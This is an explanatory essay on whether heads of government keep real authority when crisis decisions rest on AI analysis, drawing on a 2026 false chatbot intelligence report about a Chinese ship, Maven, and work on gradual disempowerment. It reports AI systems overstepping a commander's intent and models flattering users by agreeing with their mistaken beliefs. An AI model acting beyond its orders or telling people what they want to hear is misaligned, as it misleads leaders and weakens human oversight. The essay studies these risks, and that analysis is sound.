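# Whether national leaders keep real authority when crisis decisions depend on AI analysis

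## Who decides in a crisis, and where AI enters

In most states, a constitution or statute gives one person, or a small group around that person, the power to use military force in an emergency. It doesn't specify how that person should learn what is happening in the crisis. For most of the last century, analysts, officers and diplomats read the incoming reports and told the president or prime minister what they thought the reports meant. Armed forces and intelligence agencies, most openly the American ones, have since given part of this work to AI systems, which sort sensor data, summarise documents, draft assessments and propose courses of action.

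The law still requires the leader to make the decision. People disagree about how much that requirement matters when neither the leader nor the staff can check the AI assessment and they have perhaps an hour to act on it. Some think the leader stays in control, with better information than any predecessor had. Others think the leader's control becomes a formality. Still others think that deferring to a more reliable adviser, human or not, can be a proper way to use one's authority.

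### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, granted by a constitution, a law or a chain of command. Real authority is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds the formal right. The same person usually has both, so people seldom distinguish them in everyday speech.

A person can have formal authority over a decision without having real authority over it. Suppose a woman takes her car to a garage because the brakes squeal. The mechanic may not touch it without her consent, so she has all the formal authority. He tells her that the front discs are worn out. She has never seen a brake disc, she needs the car at seven the next morning, and he has offered one repair at one price. She agrees, and she would have agreed to nearly anything else he recommended. If he had shown her the worn disc next to a new one, or if she had a day free to call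 another garage, she might still have agreed, but she could have refused.

Leaders can lose real authority even when their advisers are honest and correct. Hollowing-out is the gradual form of this loss, in which real authority shrinks while formal authority stays the same. Outsiders have trouble noticing it because the same person keeps signing the same sort of orders.

### From signal to order

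A crisis decision passes through roughly six steps. Agencies collect signals, analysts work out what they mean, a briefer tells the leader, planners draw up options, the leader chooses, and an order goes down the chain of command. Outsiders can now partly reconstruct how an episode from the spring of 2026 went through the early steps. During the war with Iran, a US intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The warning was false and came from a chatbot. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) broke the story for CNN. The details rest on unnamed sources. Neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific, where the underlying intelligence originated, has made an official statement, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’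 between US and China*.

The first stage is collection, in which satellites, drones, radars and listening posts produce far more than people can read. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists jobs that governments and vendors have proposed for AI at this stage, including mapping friendly and enemy forces, spotting odd ship movements or financial transactions, and summarising news coverage. Officials say that the Pentagon's main AI platform for command, the Maven Smart System, processes about six million pages of text a day, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The leader sees none of this raw material, and the bigger loss may be whatever the software ranked too low for any analyst to open.

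AI also enters at the analysis stage. In the ship case, an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the vessel's manifest. The chatbot combined secret signals intelligence with open sources and returned the finding about nuclear components, and the analyst did not notice that it was false. Nothing on the screen would have shown why the chatbot returned it. This is opacity, meaning that users cannot find out why a system produced an output, and asking the system for its reasons does not reliably solve the problem. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which language models invented justifications that matched what users expected, and other research in which such explanations made people more willing to accept wrong advice. Those models date from 2023 or earlier. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that recent frontier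 models invent less, though they still make mistakes. A lower error rate helps, but it does not make the remaining errors easier to identify.

The leader normally enters the process at the briefing. The best-known American example is the President's Daily Brief, a secret digest for the president and a small circle. Al Jazeera's *يطالعها ترمب يوميا.. ماذا تحوي الصحيفة الأكثر سرية في العالم؟* traces the practice of briefing incoming presidents to Harry Truman, who learned of the atomic bomb project from his war secretary only after taking office in April 1945, though within two weeks. Until then, Truman had full formal authority over the weapon but knew almost nothing about it.

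Briefings condense analysis, and the source of each claim is one of the first details to be lost. The ship analyst used AI a second time to put the finding into the standard format, so it looked like any other intelligence report, and commanders treated it as one. Wording matters too. Probasco and colleagues compare two ways of presenting the same output. A screen can show a 90 per cent chance of an uprising, or it can show that in 90 per cent of past cases with certain indicators, unrest followed within a given number of weeks. The longer version gives a president reason to ask how many cases there were and whether this one resembles them. A hurried briefer is more likely to use the short version, which is easier to accept without question.

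Planners then turn the assessment into a list of options for the leader, and vendors now sell software that generates courses of action, lists objections to them, pairs weapons with targets and estimates the odds of success. The estimates deserve the most suspicion. Probasco and colleagues observe that weather forecasters, who have enormous records and known physics to work with, can still forecast reliably only about a week ahead. Uprisings number in the hundreds at most, nobody can observe motives directly, and an adversary hides what matters. Because this argument is more about missing data than about the quality of any model, it has aged better than most claims from 2024. It also applies to the questions a leader most wants answered, such as whether the other side will back down. The leader sees a short list of options with their advantages and drawbacks, but not the options that a person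 or a ranking dropped along the way.

In the ship case, the plan was to intercept and board the vessel. Military aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready. If the question had gone to the president at that moment, he would have had to decide whether to call off an operation already under way, which is harder than declining to start one. He would also have had to decide within a short decision window, the time between learning of a threat and the last moment to choose a response.

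What a leader can do at the moment of choice, the step the public pictures as deciding, depends on whether someone asks how the staff know what they claim to know. In the case of the ship, officials went back over the report, found that AI had produced its contents, worked out that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and stopped the operation before anyone boarded. They did not need to understand how the chatbot worked to find the error. But the check came late, and The Maritime Executive, citing CNN, reports that similar errors had happened before and that the US military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection.

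The order comes last, and until then the software has only informed people. An AI decision-support system gives humans assessments, predictions or recommendations but does not itself act on them. Probasco and colleagues distinguish it from physical control, in which the machine acts, such as by steering a missile in its final approach or flying a swarm of drones. Armed forces commonly promise an arrangement between the two, called a human in the loop, in which no action happens until a person approves it. Palantir, which develops Maven, says that people select and approve every target, according to Infostart's *Már a mesterséges intelligenciát is hadrendbe állítja az amerikai hadsereg* (2026).

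The promise to keep humans in the loop is worth having, but it is weaker than it sounds. In the ship case, humans were in the loop throughout. An analyst read the finding and sent it on, and commanders read the report and readied their forces. A person is in the loop if they have a place in the process, whatever they know. Meaningful human control is a more demanding standard because it requires that the person understand the decision and be able to change it.

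### Trust, reliance and authority

A leader's statement that he does not trust AI does not show whether he relies on it or who has the authority to decide. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) separates trust, reliance, authority and legitimacy, which discussions of machine advice tend to conflate. Trust is what a person expects of a system's competence and reliability. Reliance is whether and how the person uses its output. Authority lies in the organisation's arrangements for who has the right to decide and who has to comply. Legitimacy is whether people regard the whole arrangement as appropriate. An employee may have to follow a system she distrusts, and she may trust its advice on a task without accepting that it should direct her work.

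A president can rely heavily on chatbots without trusting them. He may think they are nonsense and not know that one wrote the summaries in his folder. Surveys of leaders' attitudes would miss this reliance. Two common failings also concern reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment.

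Yasseri and colleagues illustrate the part about authority with an office where an AI system recommends who should do which work. At first, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. Later, the recommendations become default assignments and employees must justify departing from them, so the system has more influence even though the technology has not changed.

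Suppose a duty officer in an operations centre chooses which threats on an AI system's list to send to superiors. The next day, the procedure changes, and the officer must send every item unless they file a reason for removing it. Few officers will do so at three in the morning with other things happening. The software, the law and the president's formal authority are unchanged, but the system's ranking now determines more of what reaches the president's desk. A review that looked only at technical upgrades would miss this shift.

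### What is publicly known at the end of 2026

Maven is the best-documented system. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017. It combines sensor and intelligence feeds in one interface, where users identify targets, weigh response options and track results. In March 2026, according to Infostart, the deputy defence secretary wrote that integrating Maven was crucial for the armed forces, with the decision to take effect by September. ExecutiveGov reported that by March the Joint Staff (the officers who serve the president's senior military adviser), the combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations) and parts of the intelligence community were using it. The Pentagon was also extending it to logistics, force readiness and simulation.

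Two details of this spread bear on real authority. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a conference that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. A single system is easier to work with, but it gives an officer fewer chances to notice that two sources disagree. The Marine Corps, which opened Maven to all its commands in October, has also replaced its manual procedure for situation reports with a Maven application, according to Terrill, who says about 5,500 Marines used the system in a single month this summer. Higher headquarters rely on situation reports to understand events, so the platform that helps commanders interpret events is also becoming the one through which their units report them.

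General-purpose chatbots have spread faster still. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, put the number of Pentagon workers on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial models, at 1.5 million. The portal now includes models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Hale also described officials using AI to generate reports for Congress, which is responsible for overseeing the department.

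Among the intelligence agencies, the CIA has been the most open about its use of AI. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed in April that the agency had used AI to produce its first intelligence report without human involvement, and he expected "AI co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years (Semafor, *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, the assistants are to draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, and the agency tested 300 AI projects in a year. Ellis stressed that humans would keep the important decisions. If similar models both draft and verify an assessment, however, the check may repeat the original mistake. Neither article identifies the subject or readers of the report produced without humans.

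The evidence for other governments is thinner and mostly concerns plans. Semafor reports that Britain's MI6 was using AI by 2024. Probasco and colleagues collected statements of intent from Russia, China, Japan, Australia and NATO. These include a Japanese target of speeding up decisions with AI by 2027 and a Chinese call for decision-making models at battalion and company level, far below any head of state.

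In December 2025, according to a source at the meeting who spoke to *Time*, Donald Trump spent hours in the White House questioning Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, with Musk present. Among other things, he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many would celebrate. US forces seized him on 3 January 2026, many Venezuelans did celebrate, and the same source described Trump as impressed. Antena 3's *Înainte de capturarea lui Nicolas Maduro, Donald Trump l-ar fi întrebat* adds that nothing in *Time*'s account indicates that Grok recommended the capture. Daily Pakistan's *Did Trump really Ask Grok about ex-Venezuelan President Maduro before His Capture?* notes that the military had reportedly been preparing the operation for much longer.

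The episode is weak evidence that a machine steered a decision, but better evidence that the six steps can collapse into one. There was no analyst or briefer between the model and the president to add caveats. Trump saw the chatbot's full answer but had no way to tell what it was based on. He was also asking for a forecast of how a population would behave, the type for which the data are poorest, and one correct forecast is little reason to trust the next.

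The public record shows which headquarters have Maven, but not how much its output influences the advice that generals give a president. It also does not establish whether model-written text has reached the President's Daily Brief or National Security Council papers, and even less is known publicly about other countries' security councils. The only source for the Grok conversation is one unnamed official, and no transcript has been published.

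Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, wrote to Trump in late October to ask how the White House retains what he and his staff type into chatbots and the replies they get (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). They argue that both fall under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes a president's official records public property. National Archives guidance requires federal agency staff to keep AI output they rely on in a decision, but each agency decides for itself when use for personal convenience becomes official business. Raskin and Garcia asked for an answer behind closed doors by 11 November, so even a full reply may not become public.

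## The case that leaders keep control

No president or prime minister is publicly known to have handed a decision on war to software. People who think leaders keep control cite this record and expect it to continue. Presidents have long acted on secret intelligence they could not check, and on this view an AI assessment is another report that a leader can read or ignore before deciding.

### What an assessment leaves open

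A leader can learn from an assessment what is likely to happen, but not how much it matters. Robert Peters, who heads the national security centre at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, gives an example in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026). He imagines a war in which American planners consider destroying a Chinese naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. A model of Chinese decision-making might give a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii.

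Even a president who believes every figure still has to decide whether a naval base is worth roughly a one-in-eight chance of a nuclear attack on Americans. A better model would make the figures more accurate but would not answer that question. Peters therefore wants commanders to treat the model as only one input, and says of the choice of targets that "humans should never cede such ground". AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues more broadly that whether to fire a nuclear weapon will remain a political and military choice, even if laws change or people ignore them.

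This is the strongest argument on this side, but whoever supplies the probability can change the decision without changing the president's values. If the true chance of a nuclear reply were one in three, a president with the same values might decide not to attack the base. Peters made up his figures to illustrate the idea, and a real model would have no comparable attack to learn from. He also cites a King's College London study in which AI used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated conflicts between nuclear powers. He sees this as a reason to keep launch decisions with people, and it is also a reason to doubt that such models behave as Beijing would, since no government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945.

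*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes a version of the case that avoids some of this trouble. It recommends that policymakers use several models to explore how a war might escalate, how the adversary might see it and how it could stop, rather than ask AI who will use nuclear weapons or how a war will end. The models could explore millions of scenarios, while a human staff manages a handful. A president who learns of a way out that nobody on the staff had thought of has more control than before. But he will still see only a few of those scenarios, and something has to choose which ones.

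Supporters of this view add that the leader answers for the result. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, makes the legal argument in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), a collection of policy briefs from a project funded by the Australian government. A state might use force because someone trained its system badly, an enemy poisoned the data, or two countries' systems interacted in a way nobody intended. Deeks thinks the state would probably still have broken international law, unless its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable. Responsibility therefore stays with governments, but this is weaker evidence of control than it looks, because people can be responsible for things they didn't control, as a ship's captain is for a grounding that happens while he is asleep.

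### AI as a help to judgment

Presidents depend on senior officers to tell them what force can achieve, and those officers rely a good deal on intuition, the ability experts gain through long practice to recognize quickly what matters in a situation. Software that sharpened this intuition would improve decisions while leaving them with people. It might plausibly do so in three places.

AI analysis could give leaders more options. A 2023 US Army handbook advises commanders who are very short of time to develop a single course of action, which they will often pick by experience and intuition. Software could compare many plans against the terrain, the weather, the forces on both sides and the civilians in the area, so that staff could spend their time on the most promising few.

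Commanders also plan with a simplified mental picture of the battle. A model trained on doctrine and past campaigns could draw that picture, suggest where the enemy might be staging a deception, and simulate where a given manoeuvre would lead. Officers have to remember that the model's output is a plausible continuation of past patterns, not knowledge of the future.

Exhaustion can also impair advisers' judgment in a crisis. Those who met in the White House Situation Room on 12 September 2001 had hardly slept. A watch or ring that tracks sleep, heart rate and reaction time could warn advisers when they are too tired to give sound advice.

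Monitoring people for fatigue is the easiest use to reconcile with leaders' control, because it leaves the substance of the advice alone and tells people something about themselves that they tend to miss. It requires their consent, and the data would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Ranking the options is the hardest to reconcile with control, because it leaves out some plans. The case so far for all three tools is that they are feasible and might help, but it doesn't show that the help outweighs automation bias and lost skill.

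In another of the briefs that Erskine collected, the international relations scholars Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that software without feelings could help leaders empathize. They first published the argument in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs* in 2024. Their focus is security dilemma sensibility, a leader's openness to the possibility that an adversary is acting out of fear and that the leader's own moves helped cause that fear. Wheeler and Holmes examine the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that some in Moscow feared was cover for an attack. They argue that AI could find patterns that analysts overlook in old and current data, and so help a leader see that the other side is frightened.

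They want the software kept in a supporting role, and worry that heavy reliance on data would leave little room in diplomacy for the trust that leaders often build by meeting face to face. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, a press summary of the article, adds that AI can interpret data but cannot experience fear or trust.

Thought experiments can show that this kind of help is conceivable, but whether a model would have spotted Soviet fear in 1983 depends on whether the signs were in the reports it read. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* warns, from the same crises, that a model trained on the doctrine of the day and trusted with the decision might have launched nuclear weapons. That warning is compatible with Wheeler and Holmes's view, because they would never give a model the decision.

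### Leaders who ignore their analysts

If leaders routinely set expert assessments aside, better software behind those assessments should be little cause for concern. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, in her article *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) and her book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), compared how leaders and their intelligence agencies judged an adversary's long-term intentions in three cases: Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration's view of the Soviet Union at the end of the Cold War. The article alone draws on 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports.

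She found that intelligence agencies concentrated on the adversary's weapons, which they knew how to count, and inferred its intentions from the count. Leaders relied on their own theories, expectations and vivid personal impressions, and sometimes ignored signals that the other side had made large sacrifices to send. She told Debenedetti (2016), in *Q&A*, that a leader's intuition sometimes has more effect than the intelligence reports.

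That is evidence of independence, but less clearly of good judgment. Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev after meeting him, and later events justified his trust. Neville Chamberlain came home from meeting Hitler in September 1938 wrongly believing that Hitler would keep his word.

Other political scientists have since studied the advisers who met with presidents, and their results support this case less well. They gathered the records of 2,685 meetings between 1947 and 1988 in which American presidents discussed foreign policy with advisers. To estimate how hawkish each of the 1,134 participants was, meaning how ready to favour force, they used Cold War surveys of American foreign policy officials. They worked out which backgrounds went with hawkish answers and applied that pattern to each participant's biography. They then examined the decisions that came out of the meetings. Of the 950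 decisions aimed at adversaries, 702 were confrontational.

Going from the most dovish mix of advisers to the most hawkish, with more weight given to those who spoke more, more than tripled the number of confrontational decisions expected from a meeting. The president's own hawkishness had no consistent effect. The pattern held both in crises and outside them. Hawkish presidents hiring hawks does not seem to explain it, because advisers' views varied at least five times as much within administrations as between them. The finding about presidents is less certain because it rests on only eight of them. Advisers were also not assigned to meetings at random, so the researchers had to rely on adjusting for the agenda and the state of the world.

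Both bodies of work can be right, because they cover different kinds of advice. Yarhi-Milo's leaders passed over written assessments from their agencies. The presidents in the meeting records were talking to people, and about one in three of their contributions asked for information or advice. Leaders may well pass over a model's forecast deep in an intelligence report, as they did the missile counts. A chatbot that answers a president's questions in fluent prose, as Grok reportedly did for Trump in December 2025, looks much more like an adviser in the room.

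A president does not lose control by taking advice. If he hears opposing arguments, weighs them and changes his mind, he is using his authority well. This requires advisers who disagree, and 64 per cent of the meetings that the researchers sampled contained some open disagreement. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, fear that shared models will reduce this variety, because people who consult the same system stop noticing what it misses. A president may then get fewer distinct views from five advisers who have read the same AI summary than from two who have not.

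### Giving the order earlier

When events move too fast for leaders to approve each step, they might still keep control by setting goals and limits beforehand. Armies have long worked this way. A commander states an intent, meaning the operation's purpose and what it must avoid, and leaves subordinates to work out the rest.

James Lacey's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) presents an extreme version of this idea. Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, expects AI that matches people at every mental task to run the opening battles of future wars, with millions of software agents and swarms of drones acting faster than anyone can follow. He thinks the decision to start such a war must stay human, because false alarms have so often brought the world close to nuclear war. After that, people would control the fighting only through the commander's intent, the one order the agents would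 receive. This document, perhaps tens of thousands of pages long, would set out what they should pursue and what they must never do.

Whether an order given to software in advance still determines what the software does depends on the order. "Shoot down any missile that is about to hit this ship" does, because sensors can measure whether a missile is on course, engineers can foresee nearly every case, and the captain can switch the system off. The two halves of "protect the fleet, and do not strike the Chinese mainland" conflict if a radar on the mainland begins guiding missiles towards the fleet. A human admiral might call Washington, but software that cannot wait will act on one half or the other, and so determine whether the United States bombs a nuclear power, a decision the president meant to keep for himself.

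Lacey's remedy is a more detailed statement of intent, written after thousands of simulations of what might go wrong. But no president will read tens of thousands of pages, and Lacey would have teams of people and AI draft them, so the software would help write the order that is supposed to govern it. He also concedes that these systems may be brittle in situations outside their training data, which are the situations a written intent is least likely to cover.

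Even when a commander's intent is clear, an AI can go beyond it by doing something nobody programmed or expected, which the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Agentic Database and Military Command* calls "insubordination by algorithm". Most human subordinates stay in line because they would have to answer for doing the same. Cody Nichols, who favors commanding software agents through intent and runs a few dozen at home as a hobby, accepts in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026) that receiving an order does not make them answerable, so the commander must own all the risk. He would learn what agents do by watching them work while they are cut off from command. This could take a while because their ability is so uneven. Nichols notes that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but failed twice at a ten-second task that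 a model three years older had solved.

Sam White's *Untying the OODA Loop* (2026), written for the US Army War College, leaves humans more control. White's commanders also decide beforehand, but they set limits, including how confident a system must be before it may act and automatic circuit-breakers that halt an exchange between opposing algorithms before it escalates out of control. Lacey thinks the side that slows down for a human will lose, but this is a forecast about a kind of war that has not yet been fought.

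Lacey's scheme also has an exception that undermines much of its promise. If the enemy attacks first, he would let the systems defend themselves without authorisation, since the first battles might be over before a president could decide. A system would then have to determine that an attack has begun, and if it is wrong, it starts a war that no human decided to start.

### Official promises on nuclear weapons

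Those who think leaders keep control can fairly point to government promises to keep people in charge of nuclear use, though these promises differ in scope. In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged to keep human control and involvement in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use. American guidance from 2024 keeps the decision to use nuclear weapons with a person. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control that decision. Congress also included a human-in-the-loop provision in Section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, according to AI Frontiers.

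The 2022 pledge is the broadest, because it covers the analysis as well as the launch. But the kind of human involvement seen in the case of the Chinese ship might satisfy its wording. The agreement between Biden and Xi covers only the final decision. None of these promises would have applied to the plan to board that ship, because boarding it was not a nuclear decision.

They also differ in how durable they are. Section 1638 is law until Congress changes it, but a president can replace the guidance. The understanding with Xi was never a treaty, and Biden left office two months later, so whether the United States honors it depends on his successors. The best sign of American continuity is the 2025 Senate testimony of General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which Peters quotes. Cotton said that his command would use AI to speed up decisions but that AI would "remain subordinate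 to the authority and accountability vested in humans".

Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, is party to none of these commitments. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposed bringing in every nuclear-armed state, or at least having each leader declare unilaterally that AI will play no part in launch decisions. Either step would help settle who gives the order, but outsiders could not verify compliance, and the question of what the person giving the order has been led to believe would remain.

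### Knowing when to disregard the advice

The freedom to ignore AI advice gives leaders little control if they cannot tell when the advice is wrong. So this view also depends on leaders being able to recognise when to set the advice aside. There is some reason to think they can, because a president may know things that no system has in its data, such as what a rival told him in private or what he is secretly willing to concede.

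But Brittain-Hale and Soldaat think the ability will fade. They use the idea of *coup d'œil* from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, which is a commander's capacity to take in a whole situation at a glance. Commanders develop and keep it through practice, and Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that officers who work alongside AI will get less practice and defer more. If they are right, tools meant to improve intuition will weaken it. Heads of government are in an even worse position, because a president may face only one or two grave crises in a term, which is too few to learn from.

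Leaders also face pressure to defer to AI. Peters writes that if models can predict an adversary's moves better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them. He means that commanders should consult them, but a president who overrules a model and turns out to be wrong will also be called irresponsible.

A more modest version of the claim is easier to defend. Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship by tracing the report to its source, which took no special sense of when chatbots go wrong. A president can ask for the same check, as long as someone on the staff can answer without asking the software again.

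## The case that leaders keep only formal authority

People who think leaders are losing real authority expect staff to get worse at checking reports, because fewer of them will know the evidence except through the software. They don't expect a machine to seize power or a law to take the decision away from leaders.

### Approving what nobody can audit

The most direct warning about heads of government comes from Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*. They look most closely at nuclear weapons, where governments have promised most firmly to keep people in charge. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike. Erskine and Miller expect presidents to keep that right, but they worry that a president who depends on AI for intelligence and recommendations will end up endorsing outputs he can "neither understand nor effectively audit". Toni Erskine also edited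 the briefs by Deeks and by Wheeler and Holmes.

Leaders often don't need to understand how a tool reaches its results if someone else can check them. Few presidents could explain how radar works, but engineers have tested it against aircraft whose positions they knew. Similarly, the officials who checked the report on the Chinese ship could go back to the intelligence about its cargo. But if a system combines ten thousand documents to forecast that Beijing will back down, the staff can neither follow its reasoning nor check the forecast against known facts, and the warning applies in full.

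Chatbots also write as though they had thought a question through. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders will mistake fluent text for considered judgment and feel that the adviser shares moral responsibility for a war. They hold that language models only predict likely text and cannot seek the truth. Their warning would still apply even if that view were too dismissive, because a leader who cannot check a model's analysis depends on it just as much when the model is good.

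The American intelligence community has 18 organisations, which often guard their work from one another, and Erskine and Miller think each will probably build AI tools for its own purposes. In a nuclear crisis the president could then receive conflicting assessments, or one merged assessment that hides the disagreement. If one agency's system put the chance of a Russian launch at 70 per cent and another's put it at 10, a briefer who averaged them to 40 per cent would be reporting an estimate that neither system produced.

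Erskine and Miller think rival assessments would make deference and opacity worse. That seems right when the president has ten minutes and can only pick the agency he likes better. If he has a few hours, the disagreement may be the most useful part of his briefing, because he learns from it that at least one system is badly wrong, without having to understand either.

A leader who cannot check the advice will also struggle to defend the decision afterwards. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British inquiry could review the government's reasons for going to war. An inquiry into a war that began with an opaque AI assessment might find only a signed order and a percentage. Erskine and Davis add that states which build such AI systems into their decisions may learn less from foreign criticism.

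Erskine and Miller call their forecast speculative, but they argue that it could come true without much resistance because international talks on military AI have mostly concerned weapons and targeting, deliberations about going to war are secret, and governments don't want outsiders to regulate those deliberations.

### A state that needs fewer people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues begin by asking why governments look after people at all. Elections are part of their answer, but they think a larger part may be that no state can run without people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff its offices. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers helped push governments towards public schooling and political rights. Citizens tend to have less influence over governments that live on oil money. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken citizens' influence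 much more widely, as software takes over their work and taxes on its profits replace taxes on wages.

For a president, officials and soldiers matter most here because they can refuse orders. Even a dictator needs guards who will obey, and a general who objects to an order may make the ruler think again. Leaders often find such people a nuisance, which gives them a motive to replace them with AI. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials, if someone can control them, will not take bribes, build rival power bases or object on grounds of conscience. Competition with other states and the cost of salaries also encourage automation.

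A leader who replaces officials with software might gain authority, at least over his own government, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that he would keep it. They expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means, and to need more AI to check the answers, until the politicians only "ostensibly" decide. Much depends on whether anyone can control the systems. A president whose staff could test and correct the software would have a more obedient government than any predecessor had. Without such a staff, he would no longer have officials who argue with him, and he would not hear about the software's errors.

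The comparison with oil is loose, since oil frees a ruler from depending on taxpayers but doesn't advise him. Kulveit and colleagues are also writing about whole economies, while the ministries of 2026 still run on people who use AI. Their account is most useful for explaining why nobody may step in as AI replaces officials. Each replacement saves money or time, and the officials who might have objected lose their jobs.

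### From the first report to the signature

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, uses the history of imperial China to explain how rulers can lose real authority while keeping formal authority. Emperors had the final word on everything but could not read every document, so power drifted to the people who carried, sorted and drafted them. Niu argues that software that retrieves, ranks, summarises and drafts documents now has the same role. In both settings, checking a document takes the ruler far more effort than approving it.

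Suppose a neighbouring country moves two brigades towards the border on a Friday night, and a prime minister has until Sunday to respond. Software ranks four thousand incoming reports and passes the top forty to analysts. A consulate has reported that the brigades left their ammunition behind, but the software ranks its note three-hundredth because it reads like routine gossip, so no analyst opens it.

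Tang emperors faced a similar problem after the An Lushan rebellion of the eighth century. They wanted military orders to travel faster than the civil service could manage, so they gave the job to palace eunuchs, the Commissioners for Privy Affairs. These men began as messengers, but in time they decided which documents reached the emperor first, and they became more powerful than the chancellor without needing to forge anything.

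The choice of reports then affects which question gets answered. Since the forty reports are about tanks and trains, the prime minister's summary gives the chance of an attack within 72 hours, and nobody has asked why the brigades moved. The leader's wording can have the same effect. Niu cites experiments in which language models agreed with users' mistaken opinions, which their training encourages because it rewards answers that people like. A prime minister who asks how to deter the coming attack may get a good answer with no hint that the attack is doubtful. The experiments date from 2022 and 2023, and newer models may do this less, though human aides have always done it too.

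By Saturday morning the planners have asked the software for ways to stop an attack, and it has produced estimates for three: reinforce the border, call up reserves, or destroy the bridges. A phone call to the other prime minister isn't on the list because it didn't fit the request. Niu describes such a leader as free to choose, but "only from the menu the chancellor has printed". Niu blames the software, which favours whatever was most common in past data. But the software may not be at fault, since a model can list forty options as easily as three, and somebody asked for a short list.

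In a hypothetical crisis, a prime minister calls up the reserves because the AI's last eleven recommendations turned out well and this is the mildest of the three options. The neighbouring country, which was running an exercise, sees the reservists arriving and calls up its own.

Approval had become routine in much the same way under the Ming dynasty. In 1380 the Hongwu emperor abolished the post of chancellor to hold all executive power himself, but the paperwork proved too much for one man. Secretaries began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could approve the slip in red ink or write his own reply, which meant reading the file and working out an answer. According to the dynasty's official history, which Niu quotes, emperors approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

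Over the following years, the prime minister loses the means to refuse. The ministry closes its border desk because the software covers the region. Officers learn that they will take all the blame if they override the system and get it wrong, but can point to the system if they follow it. When the next crisis comes and the summary seems off, the prime minister can still say no, but nobody can offer a second reading of the evidence.

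Niu's example of this loss comes from the Qin, China's first imperial dynasty. Its chancellor, Zhao Gao, brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials what it was. Some stayed silent, some said it was a horse, and Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who said it was a deer. The emperor could see the deer for himself, but he had lost the officials who would contradict the chancellor about things he couldn't see.

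Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that lost human expertise is hard to recover because rebuilding it has to compete for money with the systems that replaced it. Sahoo estimates that the loss would become irreversible in 15 to 20 years, but the estimate comes from a simulation of a world with far more capable AI and is not evidence about any actual ministry.

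Niu picked the three dynasties because each illustrates one bottleneck, so they can't show how often rulers lost control. The events of 1380 even suggest that rulers could take power back, since an emperor who disliked his chancellor's power abolished the post. A president can likewise order a ministry to stop using an AI system, provided that people remain who can do the work.

### A formula for real authority

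In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Aghion and Tirole explain how a boss with full formal authority can lose control to a subordinate. They remark in passing that a country's president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions. AI would therefore add to a limit on presidential control that already exists.

In their model, a leader and an adviser face several projects that look alike until someone investigates. With probability E, the leader learns what each project would bring, and otherwise she learns nothing. The adviser learns the same with probability e. An informed leader picks the project she likes best, whatever the adviser thinks. An uninformed leader approves an informed adviser's proposal, since a project she picked herself could easily be worse. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The adviser therefore has real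 authority when only the adviser is informed, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

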